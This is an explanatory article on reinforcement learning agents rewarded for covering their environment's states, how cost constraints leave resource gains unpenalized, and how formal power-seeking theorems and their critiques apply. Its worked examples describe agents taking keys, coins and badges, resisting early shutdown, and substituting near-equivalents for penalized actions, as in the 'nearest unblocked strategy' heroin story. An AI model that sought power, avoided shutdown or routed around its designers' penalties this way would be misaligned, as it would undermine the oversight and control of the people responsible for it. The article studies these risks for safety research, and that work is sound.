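# Cost constraints and the growth of power in agents rewarded for coverage

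## What are a coverage drive, a cost constraint and power?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The designer usually chooses a reward that measures success at a task, such as points in a game. Since about 2018, researchers have also trained agents without a task by rewarding them for coverage, which means visiting as many different states of the environment as possible and spending about the same time in each. A coverage seeker is an agent with this objective.

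An agent that spreads its visits evenly will visit dangerous states as well as harmless ones. Designers therefore add a cost constraint, which assigns a number to each state they consider hazardous and caps the agent's total. They usually assign no number to picking up money, a key or a password, so the agent's power, meaning how much it can bring about from its current state, can grow without adding to the total. The constraint might slow that growth, leave it unchanged or even speed it up.

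### A grid with a hazard and a key

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on earlier history, so the description of a state has to contain everything that matters for what happens next. A small example is a hall of six cells beside a locked room of four.

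| Hall, west | Hall, middle | Hall, east | Room, west | Room, east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 2 | 3 (door to 7) | 7 (door to 3) | 8 |
| 4 (key) | 5 (hazard) | 6 | 9 | 10 |

At each step the agent moves to a neighboring cell or waits. A wall divides the hall from the room, and the only door, between cells 3 and 7, opens only if the agent holds the key. The key hangs on a hook in cell 4, where the agent can take it or put it back. Cell 5 is a hot plate. What the agent can do next depends on both its position and whether it has the key, so the grid has sixteen states. The agent can be in any of six cells without the key, or any of ten with it.

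A policy is the agent's rule of behavior, a probability for each action in each state. "In cell 3 with the key, go through the door half the time and otherwise wait" would be one line of a policy. Every policy produces an occupancy measure, written d, where d(s) is the share of time that the agent spends in state s. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, average over an episode of T steps:

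d(s) = (1/T) Σₜ P(the agent is in s at step t)

Other researchers let the run go on forever and give later steps less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(the agent is in s at step t)

*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) interprets the discounted occupancy measure as a probability. If a run is stopped at a random moment, with early moments more likely than late ones, d(s) is the chance that the agent is in state s. A finer occupancy measure counts pairs of state and action, which a designer needs when the danger lies in an action, such as braking too late, rather than in a state.

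The layout of the environment limits which occupancy measures are possible. The time an agent spends in a state must equal the time that flows into it, from the start or from other states. In the grid, for instance, a policy can't spend time in the locked room without also spending some in cell 4 to fetch the key.

### Coverage without a task

State entropy puts a number on how evenly the visits are spread:

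H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) log₂ d(s)

In an environment with three states, an agent that spends a third of its time in each has an entropy of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, the highest possible. Shares of one half, one quarter and one quarter give 1.5 bits, and shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent give 0.92. An agent that never leaves one state has an entropy of zero. In the grid, spending equal time in all sixteen states gives 4 bits, while an agent that leaves the key on its hook can reach at most log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits.

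The agent can reach the grid's maximum entropy because it can undo every move. If it takes each available move with probability one fifth and otherwise waits, it spends equal time in all sixteen states in the long run. Some environments don't allow equal coverage. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with three states in which the agent leaves the starting state at once and then stays forever in one of the other two. The starting state has a fixed share of 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.9 the highest attainable entropy is about 1.37 bits instead of 1.58. The example also shows that an agent can maximize coverage without learning which of two possible worlds it is in. To reach the maximum, it must choose between the two final states by a fair coin toss, and the outcome carries no information about which world it is in.

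Training on state entropy alone goes back to Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), who asked in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* what an agent might learn to do without any reward signal. An ordinary reward gives a fixed amount per visit to a state, but the amount a visit adds to entropy depends on where the agent spends the rest of its time. Their algorithm handles this by repeating four steps. It estimates the occupancy measure d of the agent's current behavior, gives each state s a temporary reward of roughly −log d(s) so that rarer states get more, finds a policy that does well on this reward, and mixes that policy into the old behavior. In such a round, a state that takes up half the agent's time would give about 1 bit per visit and one that takes up a sixty-fourth would give 6, and these rewards become more equal as the agent spreads its visits more evenly.

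Hazan and colleagues also showed that the problem is easier to solve in terms of the occupancy measure than the policy. Entropy isn't a concave function of the policy, so making small improvements to a policy may not lead to the best one. But it is a concave function of the occupancy measure, and the possible occupancy measures form a convex set, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Finding the most even spread in a fully known environment is therefore a standard convex optimization problem.

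The main reason to build an agent like this is to prepare it for tasks that nobody has specified yet. In many tasks reward is sparse, and an agent that acts at random never comes across any. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player moves between rooms, picks up keys to open doors, and scores only on finding an object or reaching an exit. An agent that already covers its environment evenly will find such rewards wherever they are. Mutti and colleagues add that uniform coverage is the safest starting point for an unknown goal because it minimizes regret in the worst case. *SEMDICE* (2025) and *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) give the same rationale, and both treat coverage as a stage of training that comes before the task.

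Coverage in this sense is narrower than curiosity, because a coverage seeker has to keep visiting everything. Many exploration methods give a bonus for novelty that fades as the agent grows familiar with its surroundings. Pratticò and colleagues point out that an agent trained that way may discover many states and still finish with a policy that stays in a small region.

The designer's description of the states determines what counts as "everything". Pratticò and colleagues note that when an agent learns its own representation of the environment, the objective evens out visits over that representation and not over raw observations. If the grid's designer recorded only positions, the agent would have ten states to cover instead of sixteen, and walking the hall with the key would count the same as walking it without the key.

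### Costs and budgets

Mutti and colleagues assumed that the agent keeps returning to every state under any policy, which excludes "unsafe behaviors or dangerous states". For example, the assumption rules out a staircase that a robot could fall down and be unable to climb back up.

Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, dropped that assumption and wrote the danger into the problem as a constraint. (CEM is their algorithm for solving it.) A cost function c assigns a number to each state and action, positive for hazards and zero for the rest. The budget, here b, is the largest total that the agent may incur in an episode of T steps, on average. The constrained coverage problem is then:

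maximize H(d), subject to E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

Suppose that each step on the hot plate has a cost of 1, with or without the key, and nothing else in the grid has a cost. An agent that spread its time evenly would be in cell 5 for two sixteenths of the time, for a total cost of 20 in an episode of 160 steps. A budget of 4 rules out that policy, and a budget of 0 rules out entering cell 5 at all. The E in the formula stands for an average over episodes, so a policy with a cost of 8 in half its episodes and 0 in the others also meets a budget of 4. A policy can therefore be "safe" under this definition even if some of its episodes exceed the budget.

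The expected cost has a simpler form than the entropy. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) write it as a weighted sum, multiplying each state-action pair's share of the occupancy measure by that pair's cost. A budget therefore makes one straight cut through the set of possible occupancy measures, and the agent looks for the most even measure on the permitted side. The budget restricts only the time spent on states and actions with a positive cost. The entropy term and the layout of the environment determine how the agent divides the rest of its time.

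A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued against this because nobody can tell beforehand how large a penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a budget, the designer directly specifies how much harm is tolerable.

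The same paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments from OpenAI in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. Its cost functions are a good sample of what designers penalize in practice, and the list is short:

- entering a hazard, a circle on the floor that marks a dangerous area
- touching or moving a vase, a small block that represents a fragile object
- touching a pillar, a rigid obstacle
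- pressing the wrong button
- touching a gremlin, an object that moves around the arena

By default the cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Yang and Spaan took two of their five test environments from Safety Gym. The other three are simpler and have similar costs, for entering a hazard in the middle of a floor, driving a car too far to the left, and letting a cart leave its region. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the successor to Safety Gym that adds environments with speed limits. In the tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) takes from it, the agent incurs a cost for touching hazards, displacing them, leaving safe regions and going too fast.

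None of these costs applies to resources, access or influence over anyone. Safety Gym offers little of this kind to gain, since its costs come from practical safety problems in robot control and its arenas contain no money or locked doors. The formalism allows such costs, and a designer could put one on holding the key as easily as on standing on the hot plate. They are missing because people don't think to write them down. Ray and colleagues report the criticism that hand-written specifications fail by leaving some unsafe behaviors unpenalized, and they reply that a designer could learn cost functions from human data instead. Their own benchmark has small deliberate gaps, such as a vase in one of the goal tasks that the robot can knock about without incurring a cost.

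In the grid, a trip from cell 1 to the hook, back past cell 2 and through the door has a cost of zero, and the agent ends it with both the key and the room.

### Three measures of power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It gives money as an everyday example of power, and a person under physical restraint as an example of someone with little. There are several ways to measure power numerically. The table compares an agent at the door (cell 3) without the key and with it.

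| Measure, in cell 3 | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| States reachable within two steps | 5 | 8 |
| POWER, looking one step ahead | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Two-step empowerment | 2.32 bits | 3 bits |

**Reachable states** are the states the agent can be in after a given number of steps, and this measure counts them. Without the key, the agent can be in cells 1, 2, 3, 5 or 6 two steps later. The key adds cells 7, 8 and 9, which raises the count from five to eight.

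**POWER.** Turner and colleagues write their measure in capitals. It is the average, over many randomly drawn goals, of how well the agent could do at each of them:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a randomly drawn reward function, and V\* is the highest discounted total reward that any policy can collect from s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent doesn't control. The factor in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1). At the door, an agent that cares only about the next step can choose among three states without the key and four with it. Its power there is therefore 3/4 without the key and 4/5 with it.

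The result depends on how patient the agent is. As γ approaches 1, holding the key makes no difference to POWER, because an agent without it can always fetch it. Either way the agent can reach all sixteen states, and POWER tends to 16/17 (about 0.94). If somebody removed the hook, an agent without the key could reach only six states and an agent with it could reach ten, so POWER would tend to 6/7 (0.86) and 10/11 (0.91) respectively. A patient agent therefore gains POWER from holding a key only where it might otherwise lose the chance to get it. The measure also depends on which goals are included in the average. If the agent's only possible goals lie in the hall, the key adds no POWER.

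**Empowerment** is a measure from information theory of the most information that an agent's next n actions can carry about what it observes afterwards. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives an introduction to it. When each action's outcome is certain, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so the table's last row is log₂ 5 and log₂ 8. In a ten-by-ten maze, Salge and colleagues report five-step values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits depending on the cell, or roughly 11 to 46 reachable positions.

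When outcomes are random, the number of reachable states and the agent's empowerment can differ. If a turntable in cell 3 throws the agent into one of eight cells at random, whatever it does, eight states are reachable but the agent's empowerment is zero. Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. In one example that Salge and colleagues discuss, a box that the agent can push raises empowerment nearby only if the agent can sense where the box is.

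All three measures concern what an agent could do, while the occupancy measure records what it does. An agent built to maximize empowerment could find the state with the highest empowerment and stay there, and Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment is not designed for exploration. A coverage seeker is not rewarded for power itself, so any tendency to gain power has to show up in where it spends its time.

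The agent holds the key in ten of the grid's sixteen states. Without costs, it spreads its time evenly over all sixteen, so it holds the key 62.5 percent of the time. If the hot plate has a cost and the agent finds the most even spread that its budget allows, does it hold the key for more of the time, less, or the same, and does it go to the hook more often or less?

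## Why would a coverage seeker gain power in the first place?

The coverage seeker in the grid takes the key because it can't cover ten of the sixteen states without it. The same happens wherever power lets an agent reach new states, because the agent has to visit those states too to spread its visits evenly.

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) derives an exact link between power and coverage in deterministic environments, where an agent's K-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states it can reach in K steps. The agent attains this value by choosing actions that lead to each of those states equally often. Its empowerment therefore equals the highest possible entropy of its state K steps later.

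In practice, rewarding coverage takes agents into places that are hard to reach. *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization* (2019) compared two agents in a grid of walled rooms. The agent rewarded for varied actions stayed near its starting position, while the one rewarded for state entropy reached the last room. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) measured both entropy and empowerment in an open-world game. An agent with a novelty bonus and an agent trained on reward scored about the same on both measures, and both agents scored higher on empowerment than children did. This is weak evidence about power because the empowerment score was a sum over all states and unexplored states added little to it, so a player who covered more scored higher almost automatically.

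### A theorem about most goals

The best-known mathematical argument that agents gain power concerns agents whose goals are unknown. Turner and colleagues consider a state where one action leads to a small set of options and another leads to a larger set. Each option is the occupancy measure of one policy. The larger set "contains a copy" of the smaller one if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every occupancy measure in the smaller set into one in the larger set.

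Suppose that the larger set contains such a copy, and that the agent can't reach the states on either branch by another route. If a reward function makes the small branch strictly better, swapping the rewards of the same pairs of states makes the large branch strictly better, because that branch contains the copy of what used to be the best option. Every reward function that favors the small branch therefore has a partner that favors the large one, and no two share a partner. So among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards over the states, at least as many favor the large branch as the small one.

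*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with the video game *Pac-Man*. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, so an agent that picks the highest-valued outcome stays alive in the other four.

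Turner and colleagues prove a result about where very patient agents, which maximize their average reward, end up. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, while an agent that stays on has many places it could end up, so most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. The result doesn't cover the route the agent takes, so the agent may still pass through a state where it tends not to stay.

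The 2022 paper extends the argument to agents that don't choose optimally. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead it to the first set, some rearrangement of those settings leads it to the second. If n different rearrangements do so without overlapping, at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. Turner and Tadepalli show that this result applies to maximizing reward, picking an outcome at random, and learning by trial and error which action yields the most reward. It doesn't apply to a procedure that makes the same choice whatever its settings.

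They also connect retargetability with exploration. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, far more screens lie outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that can steer towards any final screen will leave the room for most reward functions. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave under any reward function. Go-Explore, an algorithm built for exploration, can probably learn to reach most of the level. If they are right, coverage training should strengthen the tendency to gain power once the agent gets a task, since that training is meant to make every part of the environment reachable.

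### From most goals to coverage

A coverage seeker has one known objective, so a statement about most reward functions doesn't directly apply to it. The renaming argument does carry over, and the conclusion becomes stronger. (The rest of this argument is worked out here and isn't a published theorem, and the same goes for the numerical examples below.)

Let φ be a renaming of states and φ·d the occupancy measure d with its states renamed. State entropy depends only on the list of shares and not on which state has which share, so

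H(φ·d) = H(d)

Suppose that renaming states turns every occupancy measure on the small branch into one on the large branch. The most even measure on the small branch then has a copy on the large branch with the same entropy, so without costs, a coverage seeker can always do at least as well on the large branch. This also holds for randomized policies, because renaming a mixture of occupancy measures gives the mixture of the renamed measures. The argument requires no assumption about the distribution of goals, but a cost function can break it because renaming may turn a state with no cost into a hazard.

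In a one-way version of the grid, the agent starts each run by choosing between two turnstiles, one leading into the hall without the key and the other leading into the hall with it. There is no hook, so the choice is final for that run. The first turnstile gives access to six states and the second to ten. Renaming "cell 1 without the key" as "cell 1 with the key", and likewise for the other hall cells, turns every walk behind the first turnstile into a possible walk behind the second. A coverage seeker that had to use the same turnstile in every run would pick the second, for an entropy of log₂ 10 (3.32 bits) instead of log₂ 6 (2.58 bits).

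But a coverage seeker doesn't have to pick one for good. The occupancy measure averages over runs, so the agent can raise its entropy further by varying its choice. If it takes the key in a share p of its runs, its entropy is

h(p) + p·H₁ + (1 − p)·H₂

where H₁ and H₂ are the entropies behind the two turnstiles and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The sum is highest when

p = 2^H₁ / (2^H₁ + 2^H₂)

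which is 10/16, or 62.5 percent, the same share of time as in the original grid. The agent divides its runs between the branches in proportion to the number of states it can cover on each.

If a patient reward maximizer's sixteen rewards are independent random draws, its best state lies behind the key turnstile with a probability of 62.5 percent. The agent takes the key in every run if its best state is there, and never takes it otherwise. This means about 62.5 percent of such agents always take the key, whereas a single coverage seeker takes it in 62.5 percent of its runs.

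The large branch can also be no better than the small one. If the additional options are only other routes through the same states, they do not raise the highest entropy the coverage seeker can achieve, so it has no reason to acquire them.

### Visiting power without keeping it

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) distinguishes motivations based on the path an agent has taken, which concern what would be good to do, from motivations based on what it could do next, which concern what state would be good to be in. Coverage is the first kind and empowerment is the second. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) describes central, well-connected and bottleneck states as the natural destinations of an agent that maximizes empowerment. A coverage seeker also has to go through a bottleneck to reach the states behind it, but it gains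 nothing by staying there.

In the original grid, the agent can be in at most eight different states two steps later. It has that many options in three of the sixteen states: at the door with the key, and at the hook with or without it. An agent that maximized two-step empowerment would go to one of these three and stay. A coverage seeker spends three sixteenths of its time in them, and the number of states it can reach in two steps averages 6.25 over all sixteen. It spends as much time in cell 10, the far corner of the locked room, as it does at the door, although cell 10 is the least powerful position in the grid by this measure, with only four states within two steps.

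The two objectives differ more sharply over shutdown. Suppose the grid has a seventeenth state, an off switch that the agent can enter at any time but never leave. With independent random rewards, a patient reward maximizer avoids the switch for sixteen goals out of seventeen. A coverage seeker needs to be off for one seventeenth of the time, so in an episode of 170 steps it could move around for 160 and switch itself off for the last ten. But if somebody switched it off after 17 steps, its entropy would be at most about 0.87 bits instead of 4.09, so it has a reason to prevent early shutdown if it can.

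Random events also separate coverage from power. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes empowerment as the variety of what the agent may observe minus the part of that variety that its actions don't determine:

empowerment = max [H(O) − H(O | A)]

O is the later observation, A is the sequence of actions, and the maximum is over ways of choosing actions. State entropy has no counterpart to the second term, so the turntable that gave the agent no empowerment could still be useful to a coverage seeker. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) simulates a similar case, a room in which the agent jumps to a random neighboring location whatever it does. The agent's objective can include a term for unpredictable transitions, and giving that term more weight made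 the room more attractive to the agent.

### When gaining power takes too long

Power is often a means to a goal, and one that takes time to acquire. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can move to a position with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3. From the first position, the agent can reach everything worth reaching from the second, plus one more destination. For two thirds of goals, it should still go straight to the second position, because the first is a detour unless the goal is that extra destination.

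A coverage seeker wastes steps by waiting in one place, but not by taking a detour through new states, since those states count towards its coverage. Suppose that at the start of a run the agent can enter a yard of six cells or queue for a permit to enter an archive of ten cells. At each step in the queue, it has a 10 percent chance of getting the permit. Inside the yard or the archive, it can move to any cell in one step. It can't leave the queue without the permit, and it can't return from the yard or the archive. The formula used for the turnstiles also gives the best division of its runs between the yard and the queue.

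| Discount factor γ | Share of runs in which it queues | Share of time in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 24% |
| 0.99 | 65% | 59% |

An agent that divided its time evenly among all seventeen states would spend 59 percent of it in the archive, and the most patient agent in the table does spend that much time there. The least patient agent still joins the queue in about a fifth of its runs, but mainly because the desk is itself a state to visit. It makes almost no use of the permit.

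An agent's planning can also limit how far it explores. In simulations from *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), an agent that planned only five steps ahead reached a source of food and then explored little beyond it.

### Money in and out of the state description

A resource matters for its own sake only if the designer's description of a state records it. For example, imagine a town of four places, one of which has a machine where the agent can take a coin or put one back, holding at most three. In one version, the coins have no use. In the other, a gate to four more places opens for anyone carrying three coins, without taking them.

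| | Coins count as part of the state | Only places count |
|---|---|---|
| Money has no use | Each level from 0 to 3 for a quarter of the time, 1.5 coins on average | Every amount is equally good |
| Three coins open the gate | 3 coins for 40% of the time and each lower level for 20%, 1.8 coins on average | 3 coins for more than half the time, possibly always |

Leaving a resource out of the description removes the agent's reason to acquire it for its own sake, but also its reason to give it up. When the description records coins, having none is one of the states the agent tries to cover, so it both takes coins and puts them back. In the version without the gate, it spends as much time with no coins as with three. When the description omits coins, the agent has no direct reason to acquire any. But if money opens the gate, it has to earn three coins to reach half the places it must cover,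 and afterwards it has no reason to return them.

An agent that spends equal time at every level of wealth won't stay poor if there are many levels. If the agent in the town without a gate could hold up to 100 coins, it would visit 101 levels equally often. It would have no coins about 1 percent of the time and more than ten about 89 percent of the time.

The closest experimental counterpart comes from Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, whose maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for the entropy of its future paths rather than the entropy of the states it visits. In one simulation, the agent lived in four rooms with a food source in the corner of each. It lost one unit of energy per step, gained energy by eating, and could no longer move once its energy reached zero. It got no reward for food, but without energy it had no future paths. With food worth ten units and a reservoir of 100, it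 stored enough energy to visit all four rooms, and when its energy was low it walked straight to a food source. An agent rewarded for food stayed close to one source most of the time, and an agent that moved at random ran out of energy before it had seen much of the arena. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* reports the same switch in its own simulations, where the agent explored widely when its energy was above about 15 and headed for food below that.

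These agents treat the resource as a means of moving around and stop gathering it when they have enough. Their environments favor that result because the reservoir has a limit and extra energy doesn't give access to new rooms. If more money always gave access to more places, an agent would keep gathering it for much longer.

### A built-in drive to keep options open

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that power can result directly from an intrinsic drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open, although most accounts also treat it as a means to some other goal. In their example, two regions offer the same short-term reward, but one allows more actions. An agent that seeks empowerment goes to that region because it has more control there, while an agent that cares only about the short-term reward may be indifferent.

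Their mathematical argument concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Carrying this out would take unlimited computation. Self-AIXI is a variant that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through all possible futures. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to its objective that penalizes the difference between its current policy and the optimal one, and they show that this term also appears in a formula for variational empowerment, an approximation to empowerment that is easier to compute:

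variational empowerment = −(difference from the optimal policy) + (information between actions and later observations)

As the agent learns, the difference shrinks to zero and the left side rises. They conclude that an ideal agent maximizes empowerment.

The result rests on three strong assumptions: the true environment is among those the agent considers possible, the agent has unbounded computation and memory, and it can approximate empowerment well. The paper contains no experiments. The argument also has a gap, because gaining power would mean moving to states where the second term is larger, and shrinking the first term makes the approximation more accurate without making the agent move to those states.

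The conclusion wouldn't transfer directly to coverage even if the proof were complete. An agent rewarded for empowerment gains power because its designer rewarded power. A coverage seeker gains power only where it leads to states that the agent would otherwise miss, and then leaves the powerful position. Curiosity, empowerment and coverage are all called "intrinsic motivation", but they don't give an agent the same reason to keep power.

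### Which criticisms of the theorems apply to coverage

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much the power theorems show about real agents, objecting that what most shuffled versions of an agent's goals would favor has little to do with what the agent does. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two values were swapped. That doesn't mean this person could easily have become a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes doesn't make it more likely. Training selects an agent's goals, but not by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

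This objection doesn't apply to a coverage seeker. Its designer chose the objective, and shuffling the states leaves that objective exactly as it was.

Another of Thorstad's objections does apply. It replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, there is an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would recognize that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting states was never a good guide to its behavior, and the argument about shutdown fails as well.

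A coverage seeker is on the first side of this dilemma because its objective counts states. If the sixteen-state grid had a Dreamland of 984 states attached to it, an agent that spread its time evenly over all the states would spend 98.4 percent of it in Dreamland. It would tour the grid briefly at the start of each episode, then leave and not return during that episode. But if the description recorded all of Dreamland as one state, the agent would treat Dreamland like an off switch.

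Thorstad also argues that the theorems establish less than people have concluded from them. Avoiding shutdown or keeping options open falls far short of seeking enough power to disempower humanity, and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering people could even close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The renaming argument for coverage has the same limit. It implies that the agent will use the key, not that it will take the key from someone who needs it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes a related point with the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. In the grid, a second agent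 who needed the key would find it on its hook only 37.5 percent of the time.

Tarsney's main question is when ranking situations by power predicts behavior. He considers agents that maximize expected utility and have random goals over final outcomes. If one situation offers every probability distribution over outcomes that another offers, plus some more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. If this is true only after the outcomes are renamed, the agent is at least as likely to choose the first as the second, but not always more likely. No complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choice in every case.

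The proof of this last result uses a choice between two situations. With ten outcomes, the first situation lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent and leaves the rest at one twelfth each. An agent that is content with every outcome except one prefers the first, where it is certain to get what it wants, to the second, where its chance is 11 in 12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is one in four instead of one in nine. Neither situation is therefore more powerful for both agents.

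This difficulty doesn't arise for coverage, because the objective is known and ranks everything. An agent that wanted to spread its visits evenly over the ten outcomes could reach the maximum of 3.32 bits in either situation by varying which outcome it ruled out or favored from run to run. Tarsney's proofs don't apply directly, since entropy isn't an expected utility and a coverage seeker can gain by randomizing where an expected-utility maximizer can't. But adding options still can't lower the highest attainable entropy, and renaming them doesn't change it.

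Tarsney finds that power predicts behavior best when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. No expected-utility maximizer would do better without such power than with it. The same is true of a coverage seeker, but it may do just as well with much less power. In the grid, it visits every cell equally often by walking, so being able to jump to any cell wouldn't improve its coverage. Walking is enough because the grid's description contains so little. If a description recorded the state of every lock and bank account in a city, an agent would need a way to change all of them to visit the possible states equally often.

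Discussing Gallow's work, *The Veto Variable* (2026) concedes that an argument that gives an effect's direction but not its size describes an incentive and doesn't predict behavior. For a coverage seeker, we can calculate the size, such as the 62.5 percent of its time that it holds the key, but only if the agent has found the best policy. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, yet it would be odd to say that a player has the power to win. They suggest measuring power by the policies that an agent knows how to find. A coverage seeker that never discovers what the hook in cell 4 is for will spread its time over the six states it knows and never hold the key.

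## Does the argument about nearest unblocked strategies apply to coverage?

A cost on the hot plate doesn't remove the coverage seeker's reason to take the key. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, a penalty will have a worse effect, pushing an agent towards a close substitute for whatever the penalty forbids. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, sets out the argument. An agent compares its options and finds that X is best. The designers dislike X and add a penalty that they think covers everything of that kind. The agent then takes the best option left, which may be the one most like X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

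### From heroin to altered brains

The article's example is an AI built to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it finds that it could give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for giving people heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They ban every drug on the official schedules, and it considers inventing a new one. After further bans, it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After the last ban, it goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well until it is too capable for anyone to edit. Then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

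In each round, a ban removes the agent's best option and a gain in ability gives it new ones. The argument also works only if options that resemble X do about as well as X by the agent's own standard. That is plausible for heroin, because many other chemicals act on the brain in similar ways, but it isn't true of every objective.

### The three preconditions

Arbital gives three conditions under which designers should expect the problem. The first is that the agent chooses by consequences, or by some other search that may find a similar option when its first choice is blocked. A coverage seeker meets this condition, since it compares policies by the occupancy measures they produce. But whether it can find a substitute depends on what the designer has blocked. A route to other states can have a substitute, but standing on the hot plate has none, because it is just one of the states to visit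 and the agent was already visiting all the others.

Imagine a warehouse of ten cells with two entrances, a gate that sets off an alarm and a side door that opens with a guard's badge. The agent picks an entrance at the start of each run and can then reach every cell. If the description of a state records which entrance the agent used, there are twenty states to cover, and the agent uses each entrance in half its runs. If the designer then puts a cost on the alarm and sets the budget to zero, the agent takes the badge in every run, twice as often as before. If the description records only the cells, the two entrances are interchangeable. An agent that had always used the gate would then switch completely to the badge, so in this case the argument applies just as the article describes it.

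The second condition is that the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the relevant alternatives. The article contrasts this with tic-tac-toe, where a designer who forbids the center square can check every other square for a substitute. A designer can check all sixteen states of the grid in the same way, and the simulated arenas of Safety Gym contain only a few kinds of object. Researchers have mostly tested constrained coverage in environments like these, where the condition fails. The condition holds in an office building or a computer network, where an agent prepared for unknown tasks might eventually work.

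A simpler description of the states doesn't solve this. The designer has a shorter list to check, but the environment is as complicated as before, and any cost function must assign the same cost to two situations that have the same description.

The third condition is that the designers can't fully specify what they value in the domain. Chess doesn't meet it, because winning is exactly defined. Programmers don't have to keep patching a chess program's goal, even though nobody can list all the good moves. State entropy is defined just as exactly, but it contains no information about which states are good or bad, so the cost function has to supply all of it. To write a cost function without gaps, the designers would need a complete account of harm. The condition therefore holds for coverage, perhaps more strongly than for the happiness agent, whose goal at least overlaps with something people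 want.

### No special attraction to the hazard's neighbors

When heroin is blocked, the happiness agent turns to cocaine because cocaine supplies what heroin did. A coverage seeker values all unvisited states alike, so it has no particular reason to favor states that resemble a blocked hazard. If a budget of zero keeps it off the hot plate, fourteen of the grid's states remain, and the most even spread raises each one's share from 6.25 to 7.1 percent. The cells beside the hot plate gain as much as the far corner of the locked room. The new occupancy measure is the permitted one closest to an even spread, but that closeness is a property of the whole distribution and doesn't make the agent seek out states similar to the hazard.

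Suppose an environment has 1,000 states, all easy to reach and leave, and 20 of them are harmful. The designer has listed 15 of the 20 and set the budget to zero. This raises the share of time the coverage seeker spends in the five unlisted harmful states from 0.5 to 0.51 percent. A reward maximizer whose 20 best states were the harmful ones would move from a listed state to an unlisted one and could spend all its time there.

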